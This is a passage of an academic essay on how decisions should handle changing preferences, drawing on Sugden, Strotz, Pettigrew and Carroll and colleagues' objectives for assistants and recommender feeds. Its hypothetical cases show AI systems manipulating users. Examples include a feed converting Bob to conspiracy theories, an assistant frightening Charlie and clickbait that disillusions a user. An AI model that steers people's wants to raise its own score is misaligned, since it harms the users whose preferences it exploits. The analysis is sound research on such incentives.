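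Sugden also describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. Participants heard an annoying sound and considered whether they would listen to it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number ($3.56 for 356). They then named the lowest payment they would accept to do so. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than those below. Participants knew where the first figure had come from and what the sound was like, so neither ignorance nor inexperience explains the difference. Sugden suggests that in such cases people may have no deeper preference for economists to discover.

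He argues that it can still matter to people whether they get what they want. In his example, he walks past a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks on a hot day. He usually dislikes sweet drinks but is thirsty, hesitates, and buys one. He would not have bought it if the shop had put the cans on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is therefore unstable, but his judgement that he values being able to satisfy such preferences is stable, because he still holds it after learning about the shelf's effect. *The opportunity criterion* (2004) turns this into a standard for judging economic systems by what people have the opportunity to obtain, whether or not their preferences are coherent. In its model, profit-seeking traders compete to deal with consumers who do not choose rationally, and the resulting market meets the standard.

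This view rests on an idea of the person as a single continuing agent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden says that such an agent regards their future preferences as their own, even without knowing what those preferences will be, and even if they are not the ones the agent would now like to have. The present self leaves later decisions to the later self, who may act on impulse, deliberate, or have cultivated new tastes.

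Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, therefore holds that the opportunity to make a sequence of individually reasonable choices has positive value even if the sequence ends in a clear loss, a conclusion many economists would resist. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for £50 on Monday, changes their mind, and sells it for £30 on Tuesday. They end the week with no ticket and £20 less. On Sugden's view, they were better placed because they could do what they wanted on each day.

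Critics reply that choice can be a burden. Schubert cites an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in which a supermarket stall offered shoppers either 6 or 24 jams to taste, and those offered more were less likely to buy. Sugden answers that later research did not replicate the result and that Walmart and Amazon have prospered by offering enormous ranges. Their success is good evidence that a wide range does not generally drive customers away, but weaker evidence that every addition helps, since a large shop can also arrange and filter what it sells. One can subtract a fixed amount from a longer menu's value in Kreps's sum for the effort of reading it, but then the first axiom no longer holds for choices that include that effort.

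Another worry is about options that no one wants. In Kreps's sum, a dish that is never the best under any taste adds nothing, and Ahn and Sarver likewise give no value to flexibility that a person will never use. Sugden's criterion doesn't require a forecast of which options will be useful, but it is less able to rank two menus when neither contains the other. His example for Schubert contrasts a well-stocked supermarket with a niche shop selling a few esoteric products that the shopper has never tried. He expects most people to care more about access to the supermarket. He is surely right, but only because the supermarket sells what the shopper normally buys, so the comparison depends on some knowledge of tastes.

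Sugden concedes more to the objection from temptation than to any other. Some people would pay to have cigarettes kept out of their reach, but a market that sells them a constraint will tend to sell them a way out of it too. Sugden's formal work gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's own future choices. He accepts that some people want such restrictions and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he thinks these cases are exceptional. He says that most people with inconsistent preferences do not want to be constrained.

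Sugden's position has an awkward consequence when sellers can shape what people want. He proposed the criterion for public policy, not for software, but a feed that left every video available and steered viewers through placement would resemble the shop with the chilled drinks. It could change what Bob wants without removing any of his options. Sugden gives Bob a reason to value access to whatever he comes to want, but Bob would need a further reason to object to how he came to want it.

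### Assistants that widen a person's options

An assistant could also keep a person's options open instead of guessing which one they want. This is attractive because goals inferred from behaviour can be wrong. For example, a weak chess player can seem to be trying to lose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a method based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next.

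The method repeats three steps. It records what happens while the person and the assistant act together. It then trains a model to estimate how strongly each situation and pair of actions is linked to later outcomes. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant's behaviour so as to earn more of the reward

(φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g).

Here, s is the current situation, a_R the assistant's action, a_H the person's action and g a possible future state. The functions φ, φ′ and ψ turn these into lists of numbers. They are trained so that multiplying two lists together estimates how closely g is linked to what came before. The first term takes the person's action into account and the second leaves it out. The reward is therefore large when knowing what the person did makes the outcome much easier to predict, and nothing in the formula represents what the person wants.

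Suppose someone is in a corridor with a door at each end and is equally likely to try either door. If both doors are unlocked, an observer who does not know which way she went gives her a 50 per cent chance of reaching the left-hand room. Learning that she went left raises the chance to 100 per cent, and this doubling counts as one bit of information. If both doors are locked, she stays in the corridor whichever door she tries, so her action provides zero bits. An assistant rewarded for the number of bits her action provides will unlock the doors without having to learn which room she prefers.

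But the same calculation goes wrong for someone who has made up her mind. If she always goes left, an observer can predict what will happen whether the door is locked or not, so her action provides zero bits in both cases. The assistant therefore earns nothing for unlocking the only door she uses. If she goes left nine times in ten, it can earn at most about 0.47 bits, less than half of what it can earn from someone undecided. An assistant able to influence her could raise its score by making her less sure what she wants. The method leaves out her preferences, so it has no term that would count this as a harm. The 2024 paper does study people who change how they act alongside the assistant, so the person's behaviour is not always fixed in advance.

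A designer could count the outcomes a person could reach by any pattern of actions, instead of looking at what she actually does. The assistant would then unlock doors for decided and undecided people alike. But it would also prefer a corridor with ten broom cupboards to one with a kitchen and a bedroom, because ten distinguishable outcomes provide about 3.3 bits and two provide only one. Like the diner who prefers longer menus, the assistant makes a poor implicit judgement about her tastes by behaving as if every option counted equally when the chance that she will want it is combined with how much it would matter to her.

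Kreps's formula suggests a repair. The designer lists the reward functions R_θ that the person might come to have, gives each a weight w_θ, and scores a situation s by

V(s) = Σ_θ w_θ × (the best total that the person could obtain from s, as scored by R_θ).

Broom cupboards now add nothing to the score unless some possible version of the person wants them. If the weights are fixed at the start, the assistant also gains nothing by changing her tastes, since the score depends on what she could obtain, not on which tastes she has. If the designer updates the weights as she changes, the assistant can raise its score by moving her towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, as with the forecasting objectives. Fixed weights do not protect her either, since Bob's score is the same whether he is converted or left alone, provided that both kinds of viewing remain available to him. Choosing the list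 and its weights also requires the inference about people's wants that the empowerment method was meant to avoid.

Neither version suits a person who wants to close an option. Someone selling a flat or deleting old photographs gives up possibilities on purpose, and an assistant that values those possibilities for their own sake has a reason to delay helping. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for junk food also closes an option. An assistant that prioritises keeping her options open would reject the instruction, even though she has said clearly what she wants and why.

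## The view that present preferences should govern

Alice wanted her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food because she trusted her judgement at the time more than the judgement she expected to have when hungry. Supporters of present preferences think she was entitled to give that instruction. They hold that a decision belongs to the person making it, who can decide only by the preferences they have at the time. On this view, the person may care how their later self will feel, but a later wish has no authority over them merely because they will one day have it.

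If original Bob's present preferences govern, he should refuse the conspiracy theories, as most people expect, however much he would enjoy them once converted. He may also ask someone to block them in case his resolve weakens.

But which preferences count as present changes over time. Alice gives the instruction on Monday, but by Friday, when she makes the decision, her present preferences are those she has while hungry. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain when an earlier self may bind a later one.

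### Present bias

A person's ranking of two options can reverse just because time passes. Suppose a woman can have 10 points of enjoyment on day one or 15 on day two, and she multiplies any enjoyment that comes after today by 0.6.

| When she compares them | 10 on day one | 15 on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Day zero | 6 | 9 |
| Day one | 10 | 9 |

On day zero she prefers to wait for the 15, but on day one she takes the 10. Economists call this present bias. It is debatable whether this is a fundamental preference change. Her ranking of the two rewards reverses without any new information, yet she follows the same rule of favouring whatever is immediate throughout.

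Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to discounting rewards by their distance from today. He proved that someone who keeps reconsidering will reliably follow their original plan only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate. If the woman multiplied a reward's value by 0.6 for each day of waiting, the two rewards would be worth 6 and 5.4 to her on day zero, and 10 and 9 on day one. She would be more impatient than before, but she would prefer the reward of 10 on both days.

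A reversal can happen without weakness of will. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that anyone who cares about their overall well-being in all future periods, and not just their enjoyment in each, must be time-inconsistent. Suppose the woman gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.6 and the next day's a weight of 0.36. On day zero, she gives a pleasure on day two a weight of 0.36 directly, plus another 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 because her well-being on day one will also depend on it, for a total of 0.72. The 15 is then worth 10.8 to her and the 10 is worth 6. On day one, she again prefers the 10, because the 15 is now worth only 9.

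### Naivety, foresight and commitment

Strotz described three ways people deal with such conflicts. To compare them, suppose the woman has some money on day zero. She can spend it at once for 7 points of enjoyment, or save it and then choose between 10 points on day one and 15 on day two.

| Chooser | What happens | Value as judged on day zero |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Saves for the 15, then takes the 10 on day one | 6, though she expected 9 |
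| Plans around her later self | Spends the money at once for 7 | 7 |
| Commits in advance | Puts the money where she cannot reach it until day two and gets 15 | 9, minus any fee |

The naive chooser does not realise she will change her mind. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. The foresighted chooser follows what he called consistent planning, picking the best plan among those she will actually carry out. She knows she would spend any savings on day one, so she spends the money now. By her day-zero preferences she does better than the naive chooser, but she gets the least enjoyment of the three if we ignore when it comes.

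Strotz called the remaining strategy precommitment. Because the woman's best alternative is worth 7, she would give up to 3.3 of the 15 points to have the money locked away. Strotz himself chose to take his university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities, since uncertainty gives them a reason to keep their options open.

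He was much less sure that an earlier self has the right to do this. He compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals", and asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. He tentatively proposed trusting people's decisions about future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. He would let a Mr Smith fix his savings and spending for the rest of his life, provided the arrangement began a couple of years later.

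That rule supports the woman's choice on day zero, when neither reward is immediate. But it relies on her being a better judge on day zero than on day one, which goes beyond the claim that a decision belongs to whoever makes it.

### What coherent planning requires

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond asked what makes planning coherent when tastes change. His example is a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to keep taking it.

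A naive person in this position tries the drug and becomes addicted, while a person with foresight never starts. But the person with foresight would try the drug if a clinic could guarantee that he would stop. Removing the option of addiction, which he was never going to choose, reverses his choice between the other two. His choices are therefore incoherent even though foresight keeps him from addiction. No single ranking of the three outcomes can produce both decisions, because the first puts never starting above trying and stopping, and the second puts it below.

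A naive chooser is also easy to exploit. On day zero, the woman who owns the right to 10 on day one would pay to swap it for 15 on day two. On day one, she would pay again to swap back. She ends up with the 10 she started with, minus two payments. Economists call a set of trades that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* discusses how a person can reduce her exposure to such losses by making a plan once and not revising it. A person who could do this would not need a locked account. But she would have to act on day one against the preference she has that day, and if present preferences govern, it is hard to see why she should.

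### When a smaller menu is better

Locking the money away amounts to choosing a menu with fewer options. Kreps assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse, but the woman's case violates this assumption. A menu with only the 15 is worth 9 to her on day zero. Adding the 10 reduces its value to 6, because she will take the 10.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, base a theory on rankings like hers. Their main axiom is that when someone combines two menus, the result is as good as one of the originals. The axiom allows the woman's ranking but excludes that of Kreps's diner, who prefers a menu offering both steak and chicken to a menu offering only one of them. An observer can use the woman's ranking to learn what she expects to do. If she prefers the 15 alone to having both options, and regards having both as no better than the 10 alone,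 she must expect to take the 10.

The same behaviour could come from someone whose preferences never change but who finds an immediate reward tempting. Gul and Pesendorfer had modelled this in 2001 by giving each option x two numbers, u(x) for how good the person thinks it is and v(x) for how tempting it is. The value of a menu is

max_x [u(x) + v(x)] − max_y v(y).

The person picks the option with the highest sum of the two numbers. Her score is that sum minus the v of the most tempting option on the menu. If she gives in and picks that option, its v is added and then subtracted, so it cancels out. If she resists, its v is still subtracted.

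Suppose the woman always considers the 15 worth 9 and the 10 worth 6, and only the 10 tempts her:

| Strength of the temptation | Only the 15 available | Both available, she waits | Both available, she takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

With the weaker temptation, she waits and gets the 15, but she would still give up to 2 points to avoid having the choice. With the stronger one, waiting is so hard that giving in is better. In both rows, she does best if she never faces the temptation.

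In their 2005 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory, so data on people's choices cannot rule it out in favour of Strotz's. But the two theories differ on whether binding helps the woman. If Strotz is right, the locked account makes her better off by her preferences on day zero and worse off by her preferences on day one. If she is resisting temptation, the account makes her better off by her preferences on both days, and no self has overruled another. Commitment is far easier to defend in the second case.

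### Scoring everything by the initial preferences

For a system, the closest counterpart to this view is what Carroll and colleagues call the initial objective. It scores every step by the preferences that the person had at the start, θ₀, whatever the person has come to want by then:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H).

A developer could arrive at this objective by learning a model of someone's preferences once and then training a system to maximise the score from that model over many steps.

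This view is appealing because a system earns no credit for changing what people want. Converting the original Bob only loses points, because the scores he would give after conversion never count. The viewer who prefers documentaries to quiz shows also gets what she prefers. When the system always uses the scores she gives when calm, two documentaries earn 4 and a quiz show followed by a documentary earns only 3, so the system gains nothing by exciting her first.

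The objective works less well when the initial preferences are not worth preserving. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. The system then always shows him conspiracy material, even if by chance he stops wanting to see it. Without the system, he would return to his original outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, meaning that the system entrenches the preferences a person had when it learned them.

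Lock-in can also prevent changes that would do no harm. In the cooking game, suppose the human at first enjoys only delivering soups. On the way back from a corner of the kitchen, they could easily carry an onion to a pot, which would raise the team's score. But they would then start to enjoy carrying onions and spend less time delivering soups. A robot with the initial objective therefore has a reason to block them from using the onion.

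The problem is different in Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life.

An assistant with the initial objective pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because his initial preferences give this the highest score. Once he is a poet, he would score each further step at −10. The objective does not reward changing his preferences, but satisfying his first ambition changes them as a side effect. The real-time objective, which converts Bob, leaves Derek alone because it counts his later misery.

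### What defenders can reply

Derek's case is easier to defend. He wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, so his misery does not show that the assistant misunderstood him. People knowingly accept unhappiness to pursue an ambition, and a friend who helped Derek start writing would not obviously have wronged him. An assistant that keeps pushing him for years after he has asked it to stop is harder to defend.

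Defenders could also say that Derek's original preferences were incomplete. He might have wanted to try poetry and to have the assistant respect his decision if he changed his mind. This would be a present preference about how others should treat his later preferences. But R_θ₀ has no input for what Derek wants at the time, so it cannot express this wish unless a designer adds that input.

The initial objective would have protected Bob if the system had learned his preferences before his conversion, but the designer happened to measure them afterwards, when he wanted conspiracy theories. Bob never chose to bind himself to those preferences, whereas Alice chose to give her instruction and knew what she was giving up. The claim that a decision belongs to the person who makes it therefore supports following Alice's instruction, but it does little to justify holding Bob to the preferences the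 designer measured.

The obvious fix is to relearn the person's preferences periodically. Carroll and colleagues examine a version in which the system replans at every step, judging future outcomes by the preferences the person has at that step. Derek's assistant still pushes him into poetry, but it stops once he is unhappy with it. Bob's system does not stop, because it has kept him in an outlook that makes him want conspiracy theories. Each time it relearns his preferences, he still wants more of them.

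Relearning can even cause lock-in that would not otherwise happen. A system that has learned original Bob's preferences might show him one conspiracy video by mistake. If it keeps using his original scores, it does nothing at the next step and he recovers. If it relearns straight after the mistake, it adopts converted Bob's scores and keeps him converted.

Frequent relearning also weakens people's power to bind themselves, which made the view attractive. An assistant that updates its model of Alice on Friday evening will learn that she wants a burger and drop Monday's instruction. A designer could follow Strotz's advice and ask her about next month's meals instead of tonight's. That would protect her plan from a passing appetite, but it would not help Bob after his conversion, because he wants conspiracy theories for next month as much as for tonight.

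## The view that past, present and future selves should be weighed together

If only present preferences count, what a person wants on Monday has full weight on Monday and none by Friday, unless she has found a way to bind herself. Derek Parfit, whose work inspired the case of Derek the poet, used his own experience to question this view. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on its lasting. He later lost it, and in 1984 he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Many people would say no, but the young Parfit could have dismissed the older man's wishes on the same grounds, since he did not have them. It is hard to see why some preferences should have sole authority merely because they are the present ones.

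Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book published the following year, takes up Parfit's question and argues that all of a person's selves should count. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, had already suggested that living prudently means always acting to best coordinate and satisfy one's past, present and future desires. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had argued that the psychological ties between a person's earlier and later selves vary in strength. Where they are weak, the later self may count as a different person, and earlier promises may bind that self less.

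On this view, a person whose preferences change is somewhat like a group in which only one member can act at a time. Pettigrew imagines a kidnapper who lets just one captive make decisions and passes the role from captive to captive. Whoever has the role ought to consider what the others want, because the others can't act for themselves. Pettigrew thinks a person's present self is in much the same position.

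### A weighted average

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would currently dislike, but he had watched other people's values change once they had children. His proposal is to choose the act a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)].

Here P(s | a) is how likely the person now thinks situation s is if she does a. U₁ to Uₙ are her utility functions at different times in that situation, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1.

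The person averages only utilities. She uses her current beliefs, which should already take account of what her earlier selves knew. Pettigrew reasons that when someone decides for a group, its members have no complaint if she uses the best information available, but they do if she considers only her own wants.

Suppose a woman scores career A at 10 and career B at 6. Career A would turn her into someone who scores it at 4, and career B into someone who scores it at 9. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, A is worth 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w, and B is worth 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w. A has the higher total only if w exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

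| Weight on present self | Career A | Career B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

The top row is the forecasting view, and the bottom row is the view that present preferences govern. Pettigrew's rule includes both as extreme cases.

Pettigrew argues for averaging because he thinks a compromise should stay as close as possible to the views it combines. The home buyer scored the flat at 10 and the house at 4, but expected that her later self might score them at 3 and 9. One possible compromise gives each home the lower of its two scores, 3 for the flat and 4 for the house. Plotted on a graph, this compromise lies 7 units from the present self's scores and 5 from the later self's. An average with 40 per cent of the weight on the present self gives 5.8 for the flat and 7 for the house, which is about 5.2 units from the present self's scores and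 3.4 from the later self's. Pettigrew proves that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self's scores.

The proof assumes straight-line distance, which he derives from several conditions on what closeness means. A defender of the lower scores could accept all this and still object that an average lets a large gain for one self outweigh a disaster for another. The lower scores are used to protect each self from a result she would hate.

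### Putting different selves on one scale

The scores of 4 and 9 come from two different selves, so comparing the careers requires a common scale. One of Pettigrew's examples also depends on such a scale. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Police work would make her value conformity more, and she would then score it at 10, while conservation would leave her values as they are. If past selves have no weight, her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, she should join the police when 3α + 10(1 − α) is more than 5, that is, when α is below 5/7.

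Yet Pettigrew says police work would suit her later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. A score of 5.5 would fit that description better than 10. With 5.5, she should join only if α is below 1/5.

The utilities of a single self are fairly easy to measure. We can score the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. If Aneri is indifferent between a job and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 0.6. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales, and it does not make two selves' utilities comparable. A man who kept imagining worse tortures would raise his score for a lemon ice cream without coming to like it more.

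In a group with fixed members, matching the size of a point would be enough. If one member added 5 to all his scores, every option would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. But the two careers produce different selves, so the selves' zero points have to match too. If the self produced by career A added 5 to all her scores, A would be worth 9 + w against 9 − 3w for B, and would win whenever the present self had any weight.

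Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. Suppose Aneri, now a police officer, judges that her score for police work has risen by exactly as much as she used to prefer conservation to it. That was 2 points, so police work has gone from 3 to 5. If she also judges that conservation has fallen by the same amount, it has gone from 5 to 3. Two judgements like these fix both the zero and the size of a point on her later scale.

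He thinks this is reasonable to ask of people. It is harder for someone who has not yet chosen, because she must anticipate what her later self would say, perhaps before a transformative experience such as parenthood.

### What sets the weights

Pettigrew finds few constraints on the weights, and those he finds seem to him more moral than rational. He instead offers considerations for a person to reflect on, all based on Parfit's idea that people should care more about the selves to whom they are more closely connected. Selves may be connected by shared memories, beliefs or values, or by a sacrifice that one made for another.

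He rejects the idea that rationality requires equal weights. Someone may have little in common with the person she will be in fifty years, and if that future self's wishes counted as much as her own, her decisions would feel alien to her.

Since some futures would change her more than others, the weights can differ between options. With equal weights, career B beats career A by 7.5 to 7. But suppose the woman decides that B would change her so much that her future self should get only 20 per cent of the weight. B is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, and A wins. This is sensible if she has reasons for the adjustment that don't depend on the result. But the theory does little to prevent her from adjusting the weights until the career she already favours scores higher.

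### When the choice creates the selves

An ordinary group's decision affects its members without determining who they are. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), to which Pettigrew's title alludes, focuses on choices that shape the chooser's later values, such as whether to marry.

Pettigrew gives the related case of Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above anything the novel could meet, so she would wish she had not written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. Since she would regret either choice, she can't decide by picking the one she will later be glad to have made.

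In choices like these, a person can also gain by becoming easily satisfied. Suppose the woman has a third option, career C, which she now scores at 2. It would dull her until she was delighted with it and scored it at 15. With equal weights, C is worth 8.5, more than either of the other careers, and it remains the best option as long as w is below 11/19, or about 58 per cent. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a similar worry, raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, about governments that steer citizens' choices. The worry is that a citizen may approve of the steering afterwards only because it changed her values.

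Connectedness provides a partial reply. If the contented self has so little in common with the present one that she deserves only 20 per cent of the weight, career C is worth 4.6 and comes last. But the objection is about the kind of change, and connectedness only measures how much a person changes. The same reasoning therefore reduces the weight of a self whom education or therapy has greatly improved, and it barely reduces the weight of someone who loses her standards while keeping her memories and most of her values.

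### Old wishes and shifting weights

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to let what one wanted ten years ago influence what one decides to do now. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician but now wants to study physics. She receives an invitation to join a band and an offer of a university place on the same day. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without that work she would not have won the place.

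Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Few people would criticise Roshni for letting that hope tip a close decision. Critics may reply that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. He answers that each of Blandine's past selves kept the wish for as long as it existed. This answer works only if Blandine really is a series of selves, which a critic of the group analogy would deny.

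Pettigrew argues that Blandine is obliged to give her past selves some weight if they made genuine sacrifices. But he doesn't count an effort as a sacrifice if the person expected something in return. If the young Blandine practised to become a musician, her practice looks more like an investment and so creates no obligation. The obligation arises if she worked to give her later self a good choice of careers, but it would be odd for that work to count against the career her later self prefers.

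Another difficulty is that the weights may change as a different self becomes the present one. Suppose Aneri has just begun police training and can choose between two future posts. She scores a post with some autonomy at 10 and a strictly supervised one at 4, but her later self will score them the other way round. If she always gives 60 per cent of the weight to her current self, the post with autonomy is now worth 7.6 and the supervised one 6.4, but later these values will be reversed. She would pay to secure the first post and later pay again to swap it for the second.

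Weights based on connectedness make such reversals likely, as the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued against Parfit. Many of a person's passing thoughts and memories disappear within an hour, but those that last a year are unlikely to fade in the hour after that. Her connection to her future selves therefore weakens quickly at first and slowly later, whereas Strotz's result requires a constant rate.

If Aneri gave all her selves equal weight throughout her life, both posts would always be worth 7 and her preference would not reverse, but her decisions might then feel alien to her. Pettigrew instead accepts that she can be exploited but denies that this makes her irrational. Any reversal of preference leaves a person open to such losses, so if this made people irrational, every reversal would be irrational, whatever its cause. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, although Aneri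 is still worse off for making both payments.

### Requiring every self to agree

A system could average Bob's selves in the same way. Over three steps, constant conspiracy theories score −300 with original Bob and 300 with converted Bob. Leaving him alone scores 30, because then only original Bob exists. The average favours converting him if original Bob has less than 45 per cent of the weight. If converted Bob's scores were twice as large, the threshold would be about 63 per cent. A designer would be setting these weights for Bob, whereas Pettigrew's chooser at least sets them for her own life.

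Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that needs neither weights nor a common scale. They call it ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It has two steps:

1. Keep only the policies that every reachable self rates at least as highly as inaction. In symbols, a policy π must satisfy EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ, where EU_θ is the expected total as scored by the person in condition θ and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing.
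2. From these, pick an undominated policy, meaning that no other remaining policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

A reachable self is one the person could become under some policy, even if the chosen policy never brings it about. So a system gains nothing by replacing a dissatisfied self with a contented one, because the dissatisfied self still has a veto.

The rule works well when the selves agree. One example is the viewer who prefers documentaries to quiz shows whether she is calm or excited. If the system does nothing, two quiz shows play, which total 2 by her calm scores and 20 by her excited ones. Two documentaries total 4 and 40, so the rule selects them.

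Original Bob and converted Bob disagree. Each showing of conspiracy theories takes 110 points off original Bob's total, so he vetoes every policy that might show them. Over three steps, a single showing would raise converted Bob's total from −300 to −100 but lower original Bob's from 30 to −80. The only policy left is to do nothing, however strongly converted Bob objects. The result is the same if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, so the rule avoids lock-in. But by the same calculation, the AI trainer may not nudge Diana, because her tired self also has a veto.

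Bob and Diana have only two reachable selves each. Each extra self adds a possible veto, so a system with more power to change people may have less freedom to help them. If an assistant could turn someone into a recluse who hated all assistance, that possible recluse would veto its help today, even if the assistant would never make the change. A designer could exclude the recluse, but only by judging which changes are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues hoped to avoid that judgement.

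They accept that inaction may be the only policy to pass the test in many settings, and suggest that this may be a reason to reconsider building the system. Each of the seven other objectives they compare can leave one of a person's selves worse off than if the system had not existed. They conclude that designers must either build systems so cautious that they may do very little or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They doubt that any definition of the best policy can remove this choice. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

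## The view that systems should follow the preferences people would have had without them

ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that a system could bring about, including selves that would not exist without the system. A less cautious approach ignores these selves and follows what the person would have come to want if the system had done nothing. On this view, the system should adapt when people change their minds on their own, but it should get no credit for the changes it causes.

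The example of the woman who will move home in five years shows the appeal of this view. Suppose the assistant searching for her home could raise her chance of coming to prefer the country from 70 to 95 per cent by sending her photographs of cottages every morning. If the assistant aims at her future satisfaction, sending the photographs raises its score for the house from 7.5 points to 8.75, so it has a reason to send them. If it must instead use the 70 per cent chance she would have had without its influence, the house scores 7.5 either way, and that reason disappears.

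A person choosing alone can reason similarly by disregarding a want that she thinks an advertiser created. But she can't remove her own influence on herself, so this is mainly a view about systems.

### The no-system baseline

Carroll and colleagues define the baseline using π_noop, the policy of always doing nothing. The person's condition then follows some path θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1. Chance plays a part, so many paths are possible, and the no-system baseline is the probability of each:

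P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop).

A policy influences the person if it changes these probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. If Bob starts with his original outlook, his baseline is to keep it throughout. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, his baseline is to remain one for the first step and hold his original outlook from then on.

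Because the definition compares probabilities, it can miss some interference. Suppose the woman's later taste depends on whether she has children. A system could ignore her circumstances and use a lottery to give her a 70 per cent chance of loving the country, at the time she might have come to love it anyway. This would match her baseline exactly, so by this definition the system would not have influenced her.

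### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

The most permissive design lets the system do anything, but scores each step by the preferences that the person would probably have had by then. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective. The system maximises

E_π [ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

For each step, the formula averages the scores of all the selves the person might have become, weighted by how likely each self would have been without the system.

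This largely removes the lock-in that the initial objective causes when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, converted Bob evaluates the first step and original Bob evaluates the other two. Showing the material throughout scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, and never showing it scores −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. The best policy is to show it once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Showing it once keeps Bob converted for one step longer, but the system then ignores his requests for more and he recovers.

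Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply a softer version to feeds. They score whatever the user picks from the feed in three ways: by her preferences at the time, by those she started with, and by those she would have developed under the baseline. The feed maximises a weighted sum of the three. With equal weights and invented scores, two feeds might compare like this:

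| Feed | Score by the user it produces | Score by the user at the start | Score by the user she would have become | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political rants | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Gardening series | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 |

A feed that counted only the first score would choose the rants, but it would choose gardening if it used the sum. In simulations, feeds that used the sum got somewhat less engagement and changed users' preferences less. However, the user's current preferences still contribute to the sum, so a feed could raise it by changing those preferences if their contribution grew enough.

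Even the pure natural-shifts objective has a weakness, because it neither rewards nor penalises a system for changing people. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases a trusting user but leaves her disillusioned, and she then enjoys everything less. Without clickbait she would have stayed trusting, so the objective scores every step as a trusting user would, and the system shows her clickbait forever. Similarly, Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so the system pushes him into poetry and his later misery doesn't count.

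The objective can also reward a system for changing what someone wants. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and drinks two. The objective uses the score Charlie would have given to drinking two units if the assistant had never influenced him, which is 0, so the assistant has a reason to frighten him. The actual Charlie, who is anxious and still short of his target, scores his situation at −5.

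### Cutting the path through the person

The assistant gained by frightening Charlie because his new aim changed how much he drank, and the objective rewarded the drinking. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing any reward that reaches the system through a change in the person.

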